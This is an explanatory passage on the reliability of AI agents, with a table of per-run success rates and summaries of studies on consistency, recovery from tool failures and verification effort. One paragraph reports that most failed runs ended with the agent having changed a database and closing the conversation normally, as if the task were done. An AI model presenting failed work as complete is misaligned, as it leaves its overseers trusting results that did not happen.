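| Model | Success rate per run | Tasks passed 20 times | Tasks passed 1 to 19 times | Tasks never passed |
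|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |

Claude Opus 5 passed all 20 runs on 241 of the 507 tasks. If every run had the average 66.5 per cent chance of passing, independently of the others, it would have done so on fewer than one task. Success therefore depends heavily on the task, and multiplying the average rate by itself would greatly understate how often the model passes every run.

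GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same average but suit different uses. A hospital could find out which tasks Astra always passes and give it only those. With Kimi-K3, the hospital would more often have to try several times and keep a result that worked, which requires a good acceptance test and actions that the system can undo.

Errors are also easy to miss. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed runs by 12 of the models. In 67 per cent of them, the agent had changed the database, received no explicit error from its last tool and ended the conversation normally. Someone who read only the final exchange would probably have thought the task was done. Catching these errors requires checking what the agent did. The hospital, for example, might phone the carrier to confirm the booking.

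A broader study found little progress on consistency. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released from early 2024 to mid-2026, with five runs per task. If a model succeeds on a share p of its runs at a task, its consistency on that task is

(2p − 1)²

The consistency score is 1 if a model always succeeds or always fails, 0 if it succeeds half the time, and 0.36 if it succeeds four times out of five. Consistency was low for all the models, and smaller ones were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Overall reliability, which also covered robustness and the accuracy of the models' confidence, improved only slightly over two years and lagged behind accuracy.

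The two studies seem to disagree about how well agents recover. Rabanser and colleagues deliberately made tools fail and found that most models coped well, although many did worse with reworded instructions. Li and colleagues classified 96 per cent of Claude Opus 5's failures and 97 per cent of GPT-6 Astra's as tool problems from which the agent did not recover. The studies may have involved different kinds of fault. An agent can often get past a timeout by retrying, but a search that finds no matching customer may mean that the agent's whole approach is wrong. Li and colleagues also checked for tool problems first, so any run that had a tool problem as well as other faults went into that category.

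Other tests confirm that models with good average scores don't always produce dependable results. *AutoLab* (2026), which covers long research and engineering tasks, finds that ability and stability are related but distinct, and that counting only the best of three attempts makes erratic models look better than they are. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), agents made three attempts at each analytical task. In one category, 11 of the 13 agents had no task on which they got every decision right in all three attempts, and the best agent did so on only 11 per cent of the tasks.

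Even 20 successes in a row are weak evidence for the reliability the hospital needs. A system that fails 14 per cent of the time on a task would succeed 20 times in a row about one time in 20. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below one in 2,000, staff would have to check about 6,000 decisions and find no errors. At 500 decisions a day, that would take 12 days if someone verified every result. The result would apply to later decisions only if the system faced similar conditions.
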